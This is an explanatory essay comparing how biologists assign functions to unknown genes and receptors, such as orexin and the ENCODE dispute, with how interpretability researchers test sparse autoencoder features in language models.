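# Assigning function to unknown parts of neural networks: what carries over from biology

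## Unknown parts in cells and in neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works by splitting it into parts and finding out what each part does. Researchers can now split a large language model into thousands or millions of parts, but nobody knows what many of them do. Biologists were in a similar position in the 1990s, when they began to read whole genomes and found far more genes than they could explain. They have since worked out what a large share of those genes do, largely by screening for molecules that activate a protein, disabling a gene and looking for changes in the organism, and comparing genes across species. Whether any of these strategies helps with neural networks depends first on what the parts are in cells and in networks, and on how researchers identified them.

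### Genes, proteins and receptors

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a product, usually a protein. Proteins are folded chains of amino acids that carry out most of a cell's functions, from speeding up chemical reactions to passing on signals. A receptor is a protein, usually on the cell surface, that starts a signal inside the cell when a particular molecule binds to it. That molecule is called the receptor's ligand, or its endogenous ligand if the body makes it.

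About 4% of human genes encode G protein-coupled receptors, the largest family of receptors, according to *Orphan G protein-coupled receptors* (Jobe and Vijayan, 2024). Each receptor crosses the cell's outer membrane seven times, and together they relay the signals of roughly two-thirds of hormones and neurotransmitters. Biologists call a receptor an orphan when they have not established which of the body's own molecules binds to it (its endogenous ligand). About 30% of the roughly 400 human receptors in this family that are not involved in smell are still orphans.

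Orphans exist because biologists can now find a gene without knowing what its protein does. Classical geneticists started from a trait, such as a yeast strain's failure to grow on some sugar, and looked for the gene behind it. With sequencing, the gene can come first. Protein-coding genes begin and end with recognisable signals in the DNA, so software can pick out probable genes from the sequence alone and translate each one into a chain of amino acids. The resulting catalogue initially lists no function for most of its parts.

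Yeast was already one of the most intensively studied organisms by 1992, and most biologists assumed that few of its proteins remained to be found. Wood, Lock and colleagues (2019) recount in *Hidden in plain sight* that researchers that year sequenced a whole yeast chromosome, the first from any organism whose cells have a nucleus, and found five previously undetected genes for every one already mapped. The full yeast genome followed in 1996, and more than half of its genes gave no hint of a biochemical activity or a wider role. Progress in assigning roles was fast for some years and then slowed. By 2018 biologists could assign a role to 82% of the proteins of budding yeast, up from 77% a decade earlier. Wood and colleagues counted 3,117 human proteins with no known role, roughly one in six.

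Counts of unknown genes in bacteria depend heavily on the criterion. *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* (Vaccaro, Mengoni and Fagorzi, 2026) cites a count in which about 1,600 genes of *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, lacked experimental evidence of function. That was 34% of its genes. Biologists had at least some clue about what most of these genes do, but none about 111 of them. A newer estimate is 738 unknown genes, or 15.5%. Across all sequenced genomes, including DNA taken straight from soil or seawater, the unknown share is between 40 and 60%, because most species have never been studied as closely as *E. coli*.

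Researchers also study the proteins of a single species unevenly. Wood and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of research on human proteins still goes to the 10% that biologists knew before the human genome was sequenced. Some genes' roles also do not show up under standard laboratory conditions. Of the fission yeast genes with no known role, 3.6% affect growth or survival under those conditions, and 26.1% do so when researchers expose the cells to particular chemicals. A gene's role can therefore remain unknown because nobody has studied the gene or because nobody has tested the cell under conditions where the gene matters.

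### How biologists found the role of orexin

In discovering orexin, a signalling molecule in the brain, researchers applied all three strategies to one system within about two years. Their initial label for its function turned out to be largely wrong.

In the late 1990s Takeshi Sakurai, Masashi Yanagisawa and their colleagues set out to find ligands for orphan receptors. *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University* describes their method. They put each of a series of orphan receptor genes into its own line of cultured cells, so that the cells made the receptor. They then separated tissue extracts into fractions by liquid chromatography, which sorts molecules by how they move through a column, and applied the fractions to the cells. A brief rise in calcium inside a cell indicated that something in a fraction had activated the receptor. Cells with a receptor then known as HFGAN72 reacted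 strongly to fractions from brain. The team purified the active substance, which was a peptide, a short chain of 33 amino acids. A second, weaker peptide of 28 amino acids came from the same precursor protein. A search for genes resembling HFGAN72 then led to a second receptor, which responded to both peptides.

The evidence matching the two orphan receptors to their peptides was solid, and anyone could repeat the test. The evidence for the peptides' proposed role in feeding was weaker. The only neurons that made them lay in and around the lateral hypothalamus, a region that physiologists associated with feeding. Rodents have only 3,000 to 7,000 of these neurons, according to the 2022 review *Orexin Signaling*. Rats ate more after an injection of either peptide into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, and fasting raised the activity of the precursor gene. The team named the peptides orexins,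 after the Greek word for appetite. Another group, led by Luis de Lecea and Greg Sutcliffe, had independently found the same molecules by looking for genes that are especially active in the hypothalamus. They had named them hypocretins, and both names are still used.

Orexin made animals eat when researchers injected it in the morning, when rodents normally sleep, but not at other times of day (Saper, 2026, *Mignot and Yanagisawa win Lasker prize*). To find out why, Yanagisawa's group bred knockout mice, which had a disabled orexin gene. The mice's feeding and body weight differed only subtly from normal, though they should have eaten much less or lost weight if orexin mainly controlled appetite. Infrared video at night, when mice are usually awake, showed them freezing for a moment or dropping suddenly into sleep, often while interacting with cagemates. *Narcolepsy in orexin knockout mice*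 (Chemelli, Willie and colleagues, 1999) confirmed with recordings of brain activity that the condition closely resembled human narcolepsy, a disorder in which patients fall asleep abruptly and may lose muscle tone while awake.

Emmanuel Mignot's group at Stanford had meanwhile spent ten years working on the same system, starting from a disease whose gene was unknown. Some Dobermans and Labradors inherit narcolepsy as a simple recessive trait, so the group bred affected dogs and looked for stretches of DNA that were always inherited with the disorder. An early marker resembled part of a human immune gene, which suggested an immune cause. The resemblance was a coincidence and the sequence had no functional significance, but its position was still useful. In 1998 the group found that two genes on either side of the region were close together on both dog chromosome 12 and human chromosome 6.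 The order of genes there had evidently survived since the common ancestor of dogs and humans, so the group could use the much more detailed human map to guide the search in dogs. This narrowed the candidates to two genes, one of which was the gene for the second orexin receptor. In *The sleep disorder canine narcolepsy is caused by a mutation*, Lin and colleagues (1999) reported that narcoleptic dogs carried a disrupted copy of this gene. The two breeds had different mutations, each of which left the receptor unable to function.

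The reports on the mice and the dogs appeared two weeks apart in August 1999. They supported each other better than two repetitions of one experiment would have, because the mice lacked the ligand and the dogs lacked a working receptor, yet both had symptoms of narcolepsy. The earlier screen also helped explain the dog result. If the Stanford group had traced narcolepsy to the same gene two years earlier, neither the receptor nor its ligand would have been known.

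Narcolepsy in humans also involves orexin. Nishino and colleagues (2000), in *Hypocretin (orexin) deficiency in human narcolepsy*, could not detect the peptide in the spinal fluid of seven of nine patients, but found it in all eight people in the comparison group. Yet very few patients have mutations in the orexin genes. They have lost the neurons that make orexin, probably to an attack by their own immune system. The animal studies had identified the right signalling system, but the fault in it is usually different in humans. Drugs that block orexin receptors now treat insomnia, and in 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved oveporexton, the first drug for narcolepsy that restores the missing signal.

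The feeding experiments correctly showed that orexin made rats eat more. It may have done so by waking them, since an animal that is awake eats. This is one explanation that fits all the results, but it is an inference that Saper does not spell out. The error was to infer what orexin is for from a real effect seen under one condition and in a suggestive location.

### The parts of a language model

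A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, the model holds a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. The vector begins as a representation of the token alone. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

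Each layer of a standard transformer, the design behind today's language models, contains two kinds of parts. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives every earlier token a weight and adds the weighted mix of what those tokens' vectors contain to the current token's stream. A neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple function such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

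Unlike a biologist, a researcher studying a neural network can see every part and every connection, but lacks a sensible way to divide them up. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts occur in any one piece of text, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other. If superposition is the cause, the natural part to study is a direction in the space of neuron activity, which need not line up with any single neuron.

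### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the model's activity on one token, a vector x, and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, with a fixed direction d and an activation f that changes from token to token. The encoder computes all the activations at once:

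f = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

Here E is a matrix with one row of weights for each feature, and b and e are vectors of constants that the SAE learns along with E. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the n features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training adjusts the weights, the constants and the directions to make the following quantity small on average over a very large number of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

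The squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, so training leaves most features at zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many later SAEs drop the L1 penalty and keep only the k largest activations on each token, a variant called TopK.

An invented example with three numbers and five features shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activity on some token is x = (4, 4, 2) and b = (1, 0, 0), so the encoder works on x − b = (3, 4, 2). For simplicity, let each feature's encoder weights equal its direction and let every entry of e be −0.1.

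| Feature | Direction | Sum before ReLU | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.9 | 4.9 | (2.94, 3.92, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −2.1 | 0 | none |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.9 | 1.9 | (0, 0, 1.9) |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.3 | 0 | none |

Adding b and the two contributions gives x̂ = (3.94, 3.92, 1.9). The squared error is 0.02, and with λ = 0.01 the penalty on the activations is 0.068. Two of the five features account for nearly all of the activity on this token. Neither this calculation nor training requires knowing what feature 2 or feature 4 stands for. An SAE produces a list of parts without their functions, much as a sequencing machine does.

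Even a small model can yield a long list of features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion data points of activity from a one-layer model with only 512 neurons, and obtained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They studied one of 4,096 in detail. Two of their tests of a good dictionary concern single features. A researcher should be able to describe the conditions under which a feature is active (its trigger) and what changing its activation does later in the model (its effect). For orexin, the screen established what triggered the receptors well before anyone understood the effect.

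Features, neurons and attention heads are components, which are parts of a network that researchers can study individually. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out some computation, such as adding two numbers. To test what a component does, researchers intervene while the model is running. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on another input. Setting feature 4 to zero in the example subtracts (0, 0, 1.9) and leaves (4, 4, 0.1) for the rest of the model. In steering, they increase the contribution instead. Raising feature 4 from 1.9 to 10 changes the activity to (4, 4, 10.1). Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, and the chatbot brought the bridge into its responses whatever the subject. Ablation is the counterpart of a gene knockout, and steering is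 much like injecting orexin into a rat.

### Why unknown features matter

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to study unlabelled features as well as the ones that have clear descriptions. SAEs had just done badly in large comparisons with simpler methods, and Peng and colleagues noticed that in every failure the researchers had chosen the concept beforehand. For example, they asked whether a text was about a basketball player, or told the model to mention a particular bridge. Other tools can do these tasks. A classifier that works directly on the model's activity has at least as much information as one that works on the SAE's reconstruction, and a model trained to follow instructions will mention a bridge if the user asks.

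The successes came in tasks where the goal was to identify an unknown concept. In one, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe those features. This produced hypotheses about readers that nobody had supplied in advance. In another, researchers used features to find out what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem. A classifier cannot do this because someone must first decide what it should detect. Peng and colleagues see the same use in auditing, where the concept that biases a model's output may be one that no auditor would have thought to test for. The 2026 conference version, Peng, Movva and colleagues' *Position*, keeps the argument, but its title omits the advice against acting on known concepts.

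The argument is persuasive within its scope, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean a concept that the researcher did not specify. In their examples, a readable description follows quickly, because a language model compares texts that strongly activate the feature with texts that do not, and states what the first group shares. If this step fails, or the description is vague or false, a researcher gets no hypothesis about headlines and an auditor gets no finding. The two successes also need different amounts of knowledge. For headlines, it is enough to describe what activates the feature, because the question is only which texts attract readers. To explain why a model wrote a particular line of verse, a researcher also has to know the feature's effect, which a list of the texts that activate it does not show.

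## What it means for a part to have a function

Rats eat more after an injection of orexin, but biologists now describe its main function as keeping animals awake. To say this, they need to distinguish a part's function from its other effects. Philosophers of biology have two main accounts of this distinction. The accounts lead to the same conclusions about most organs, but they can lead to different ones about stretches of the human genome and components of neural networks.

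### Activity, causal role and selected effect

A beating heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both are activities, which are things the heart does, whether or not they matter to anything else. Pumping also has a causal role, because it contributes to the whole body's ability to carry oxygen and food to its tissues. Finally, pumping is a selected effect, because it explains why animals have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. The sound is useful to doctors, but it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

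The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed the causal-role account in *Functional Analysis* (1975), which defines a part's function relative to an explanation of some capacity of a larger system. A part has the function of doing F if it can do F and an adequate explanation of the system's capacity relies partly on that ability. A worker on an assembly line can do many things, but the worker's function is whichever of them helps explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, the same worker may have a different function for each.

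On this account, a part can have a function without being necessary. A person's left kidney removes waste from the blood, even though the right one could normally do so alone. Cummins used this example against earlier philosophers who tried to define functions as necessary conditions.

The definition risks admitting too much. The heartbeat helps to explain the body's capacity to produce a throbbing noise, so making noise might count as a function of the heart. Cummins replied that this explanation is nearly trivial, because the parts do much the same thing as the whole. Such explanations are worth more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the system's and different in kind, so that the way the parts are organised explains most of what the system can do. Cummins accepted that this makes function a matter of degree.

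Selected-effects accounts of function start from why a part is there. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that F is the function of a part if the part is there because it does F, and F results from the part's being there. *Functional explanation* gives a well-known counterexample. A pebble in a stream props up a rock, and without the rock the current would wash the pebble away. The pebble is therefore there because it props up the rock, but nobody would call this its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided the problem by tying a part's function to what its ancestors did, since a pebble has no such ancestors. The function of a heart, for example, is what earlier hearts did that helped animals survive and produce offspring with hearts of their own.

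### The ENCODE dispute

In 2012 the ENCODE consortium, which had mapped biochemical activity across the human genome, claimed that 80.4% of human DNA is functional. News reports announced the end of "junk DNA", the idea that much of the genome does nothing for the organism. Only about 2% of the genome encodes proteins. Evolutionary studies suggest that natural selection removes harmful mutations in 3 to 15% of the genome, according to *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*. ENCODE's figure was much higher because the consortium counted any stretch of DNA that showed one of several signs of activity. These included transcription (the copying of DNA into RNA), likely binding sites for regulatory proteins, and certain chemical marks.

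Dan Graur and colleagues criticized ENCODE's reasoning in 2013, as did W. Ford Doolittle. *On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet, 2017) later separated two mistakes in it. The first is a logical error. Genes that matter to an organism are biochemically active, but it does not follow that all biochemically active DNA matters, since molecules in a crowded cell also meet by accident. The second is a switch between two meanings of "function", which can refer to what DNA does now (its causal role) or what it was selected for doing (its selected effect). Supporters of junk DNA hold that much of the genome has no selected effect, whereas ENCODE's evidence concerned causal roles. For example, certain repeated sequences play a causal role in Huntington's disease, but nobody thinks they exist in order to cause it.

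ENCODE's evidence may not establish even a causal-role function. For Cummins, a part has a function only if it helps explain a capacity of the whole system, and a map of transcribed sites does not identify such a capacity. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) similarly objected, in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, that if researchers may choose any system and any capacity, every effect becomes a function.

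Doolittle and Brunet proposed asking three questions about a piece of DNA. Does it have any detectable effect beyond its presence? Does that effect now help the organism survive and reproduce? Is the DNA there because past selection favored that effect? ENCODE had addressed only the first question. The consortium's members later wrote more cautiously and recommended combining biochemical, genetic and evolutionary evidence. Doolittle and colleagues objected that better methods would not settle what "function" means.

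### Random DNA as a control

Interpreting ENCODE's map requires knowing how active DNA is when it has no function. The computational biologist Sean Eddy proposed measuring this by putting very long stretches of random DNA into a cell. He predicted that the random DNA would show the same kinds of activity that ENCODE had measured, as the blog Sandwalk (2025) recounts.

The prediction held in yeast. In *Functional analysis of a random-sequence chromosome*, Gvozdenov, Barcutean and Struhl (2023) built 18,000 computer-generated random letters of DNA into an extra yeast chromosome. The cells transcribed nearly all of it, in both directions, and the resulting RNA was about as abundant as RNA from typical genes. The cells made the random RNA about three times as fast but also broke it down sooner. Its amount also varied more between repetitions of the experiment, which suggests that evolved sequences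 make transcription steadier.

In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (2024), Camellato, Brosh and colleagues reversed the sequence of a human gene and its surrounding DNA, about 101,000 letters in all. Reversal destroys the gene's instructions but preserves features such as the proportions of the four letters. In yeast, transcription began at about three times as many sites in the reversed DNA as in the same length of yeast DNA. In mouse stem cells, by contrast, the reversed DNA was silent, although the same gene written forwards worked normally.

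Camellato and colleagues also placed a useful gene at eight of the start sites in the foreign DNA in yeast, four of them in the reversed version. At all eight, the yeast made enough of the gene's protein to grow without a nutrient it otherwise needed. An accidental activity can therefore have a large effect once an experimenter gives it something to act on. By analogy, a strong response to steering shows what a network component can make the model do, which may differ from what the component normally contributes.

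One reversed gene is a small sample, and critics pointed out that transcription is patchy at that scale even in ordinary human DNA. In *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise* (2026), Adey, Maddock and colleagues therefore used a deep-learning model to predict transcription start sites across whole genomes. It predicted about 2.26 million in the normal human genome and 523,000 in a reversed one. When they shuffled all the letters across the genome, the number fell to 101. They concluded that noise does not explain most human transcription. The excess might come from selection or from a tendency of mutations to create start sites, so activity above the random baseline does not prove a selected effect.

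The same group also studied human cells that carry about 40% of the genome of thale cress, a small plant. In *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) report that these cells transcribe the plant DNA, though more sparsely than human DNA and mostly at places unrelated to the plant's own genes. They describe human transcription as "a mix of background noise and function".

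Transcription is therefore very weak evidence of function in yeast and somewhat better evidence in mammals. The size of the baseline also depends on how much of the original structure the randomised version keeps. Researchers face the same choice when they compare SAEs from trained and randomised networks.

### Does training give components a function?

A selected effect requires a history of selection, and for a neural network the obvious candidate is training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes this argument while considering whether language models have mental states: the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly describes gradient descent, the standard training method, as selection acting on weights that start at random values. Set out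 in steps, the argument is:

1. The function of a part is the effect that explains why the part is there.
2. Training changes weights because of their effect on the loss.
3. Whatever remains after training is there because it helped to reduce the loss.
4. The components that researchers study are made of weights that training shaped in this way.
5. Therefore each component has a function, which is the effect by which it helped to reduce the loss.

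The claim about how training changes weights is correct. In its simplest form, gradient descent updates each weight w by the rule

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss L rises as w rises, and η is a small constant. Suppose that raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002. The rate is then 2, and with η = 0.01 the update lowers the weight by 0.02. The weight's effect on the loss directly determines how the weight changes.

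In evolution, mutations arise regardless of what they do, and Cummins based an objection to the selected-effects account of function on this. Selection can remove organisms whose genetic plan is bad, but it cannot alter a plan, so Cummins argued that it does not explain why an organism has a given part. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* replies that hearts helped species survive by circulating blood, which is part of why there are hearts today. Whoever is right about organisms, the objection has little force for neural networks, because gradient descent does alter a network's plan.

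Millikan's and Neander's accounts of function rely on copying, which training lacks. A weight stays in one network and changes. Applying these accounts to training therefore requires a broader idea of selection that includes adjusting and keeping a thing as well as copying it.

A more serious weakness is the claim that whatever remains must have helped. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its rate is zero, and the rule above leaves it at its random starting value. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this may be too weak to remove everything useless before training ends. A part that helped early in training could also remain after it stops being useful. Similarly, Doolittle and colleagues explain that complex features of genomes can arise without selection, and that in small populations chance can preserve even harmful ones. We can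 conclude from the rule for updating weights only that useless leftovers are possible in networks, not how common they are.

Training can also produce by-products, like the sounds a heart makes as it pumps blood. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models encode linguistic properties even when their training task does not require them. A researcher can read such a property from the model's activity, as a doctor can listen to a heart, even if the model never uses it.

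The argument is weakest for SAE features. Engineers put attention heads and neurons into the design, but the model's training determined what they compute. An SAE feature comes from the SAE's own training, which rewards accurate reconstruction of the model's activity with few active features and takes no account of how well the model predicts text. Strictly speaking, then, the selected effect of a feature is to help the SAE reconstruct that activity. Transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome, are similar. Selection explains why they are there, but it favoured their own spread rather than any benefit to the organism.

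A feature might still inherit a function from the model if its direction matches something the model's weights write and later read. Researchers have to show this match for each feature. Hu and colleagues note that SAE features are not a unique way of dividing up a model's activity. If two SAEs divide the same activity differently, the model's training history cannot by itself explain why one SAE has a feature that the other lacks.

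### A usable form for functional claims

For network components, causal role is the more practical notion, because researchers can test it without reconstructing how a component arose. Recent work on interpretability also supports this view. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws on philosophical accounts in which explaining a phenomenon means identifying the components and activities responsible for it, which indicates how to change it. It also warns that neurons and attention heads often do not correspond to meaningful roles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats what activates a component and what the component affects downstream as separate research questions.

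Hu and colleagues add that showing a component is causally relevant does not establish its causal role. If ablating a component changes a behaviour, the behaviour depends on the component in some way, but several accounts of what the component does may fit the result. They recommend stating the operation the component supposedly performs, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave roughly unchanged.

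These requirements fit into one sentence: a component responds to a trigger, has an effect, and thereby contributes to a named capacity under stated conditions. The table applies this form to two biological parts and to an invented SAE feature.

| Part | Trigger | Effect | Capacity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Electrical signals from its pacemaker cells | Pushes blood into the arteries | Carrying oxygen to the tissues | Working valves and enough blood |
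| Second orexin receptor | Binding of orexin | Starts a signal inside the neuron | Staying awake | Dogs, during normal waking hours |
| Invented bracket feature | An opening bracket with no partner yet | Raises the probability of a closing bracket | Writing code with matching brackets | Python code, with fewer than 50 tokens between brackets |

Each entry needs its own evidence. A researcher could establish what triggers the bracket feature by checking which texts activate it, and establish its effect by changing its activation and measuring the probability of a closing bracket. To support the claim about capacity, the researcher would have to show that this effect helps the model match brackets in the code it writes. If ablating the feature left performance intact, that would not rule out such a contribution, because another component might take over, as one kidney can for the other.

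The conditions limit how broadly a claim applies. The early feeding result for orexin, for instance, held only for injections in the morning. Naming the capacity keeps researchers from treating any measurable change in the model's output as a function. When researchers have only a list of texts that activate a feature, they can fill in the trigger but should leave the effect and the capacity blank.

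## Whether a dictionary feature is a real part of the network

A gene is part of an organism's DNA whether or not anyone studies it. Two laboratories can use different methods to disable the same gene and still be working on the same stretch of DNA. An SAE feature, by contrast, comes from one SAE. If researchers train another SAE with a larger dictionary, the feature may split into several, merge with another or disappear, even though the language model has not changed.

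Screening, knockouts and species comparison all depend on the part existing before the experiment. The orexin team knew that HFGAN72 was a single protein, so its response to brain extract was a fact about the cell. The texts that activate an SAE feature depend directly on the SAE's encoder, and they are evidence about the model only if the feature matches something in it. If ablating a feature changes little, the model may have a backup, or the SAE may have spread one of the model's variables over several features. If a feature seems to be missing from another model, the SAEs may differ rather than the models. These problems follow from how SAEs work, and researchers have tested how serious they are.

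### Recovering known features from synthetic data

Nobody has a list of the correct features of a real language model, so researchers sometimes test SAEs on artificial activity built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They gave every SAE a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, two numbers that researchers don't know for real models.

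They measured the quality of the reconstruction by its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

Here m is the mean of all the data points. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Recovery was measured by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest dictionary feature, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

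When all 3,200 directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. Three other recent designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. BatchTopK found 3. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it limits the number of active features separately for every data point, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

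In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about 6% of data points and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. A rare direction adds little to the average error, so training does little to recover it.

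Earlier synthetic tests had given better results, but they typically used dictionaries only about twice as large as the number of dimensions. Dictionaries for language models are often at least 32 times as large, as in this experiment. The directions here were also independent of each other, unlike most concepts in real text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on it with 20 active features, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, although explained variance was at least 0.77 throughout. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, even when the activity is a sum of fixed directions, which nobody has established for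 language models.

### SAEs with random parts

To test SAEs on real activity, Korznikov and colleagues used a negative control. They trained SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B but kept some of each SAE's parts at or near their random starting values. If a metric detects meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should score clearly better on it than these partly random ones.

They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from the passages that activate it most. Another copy of the model then used the description to guess which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Probing measures how well the single most informative feature identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment. For causal editing, they replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally, the edited model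 then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, with 160 active features per token.

| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
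| Soft-frozen decoder | Feature directions, which can move only a limited distance | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Feature directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each feature | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best frozen scores were 0.69 on probing (against 0.72 for the trained SAE), 0.73 on causal editing (against 0.72) and 0.87 on interpretability (against 0.90). These scores come from different frozen versions, and no single version matched the trained SAE on every measure. With fully random directions, the causal editing score fell to 0.55.

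The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which still allows a component of 0.6 at right angles to the start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a feature could stay within the limit and still point much closer to a true concept than a random direction typically would. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which leaves a component of 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68, so a small amount of learning may be enough to do well on this test.

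Freezing the decoder fixes the direction that a feature writes, but training can still change what activates the feature, and both interpretability and probing depend on the activations. The frozen encoder is therefore a stricter control for these two metrics. About 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, a high rate of convincing labels for features with random encoder weights, but the trained SAE's average score was much higher, at 0.90.

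Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so a non-significant gap is weak evidence that the versions perform equally. Causal editing was also nearly useless at two of the three layers, where every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone, so even the trained SAEs probably edited very little at those layers.

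As with the random DNA in yeast, the control weakens the evidence without showing that the parts lack functions. Because a partly random SAE gets a label score of 0.87, a trained SAE's score of 0.90 doesn't show whether its features match anything in the model. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a critique of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend reporting how far a new SAE exceeds all three baselines on each metric.

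Some later tests separate trained features from random ones more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) checks whether a feature is active on passages written to fit its name, then repeats the check with passages written for a different feature. Random directions and the individual coordinates of the model's activity passed the check on 36 to 66% of the mismatched passages, because they are active on almost any text. SAE features passed on 2 to 4%. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares trained SAEs with random-direction ones on models including the vision model DINOv2. In one layer, the random version had about 1,177 of its 6,144 features active and left 18.5% of the variance unexplained. The trained SAEs left less unexplained with fewer active features, but a description that does better on both measures can still divide the activity in ways that don't match the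 network's real parts.

A negative control should be paired with a positive one, because a metric that gives everything a low score would pass the negative control. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data for this, with an SAE that has the true directions and activations built in. A sound metric should rank this SAE above SAEs with random or shuffled weights.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

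Researchers can also randomise the language model and train the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and randomised the other weights in the same way. They also used the models before any training.

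A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new passages activated that feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions did noticeably worse in the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

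This control suggests that readable features can come from the text and the architecture, without any learning. Even a random transformer gives the word "cat" the same starting vector every time, so its activity carries information about which word it has received. An SAE can pick this out, and "active on the word cat" is then an accurate label, but it doesn't describe anything the model has learned. A random transformer preserves much of the original structure, as the reversed human gene did, so the comparison can rule out only explanations that depend on that structure.

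Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They also cite a chess experiment in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, do not correspond to single tokens. Their claim is that high average label scores do not show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

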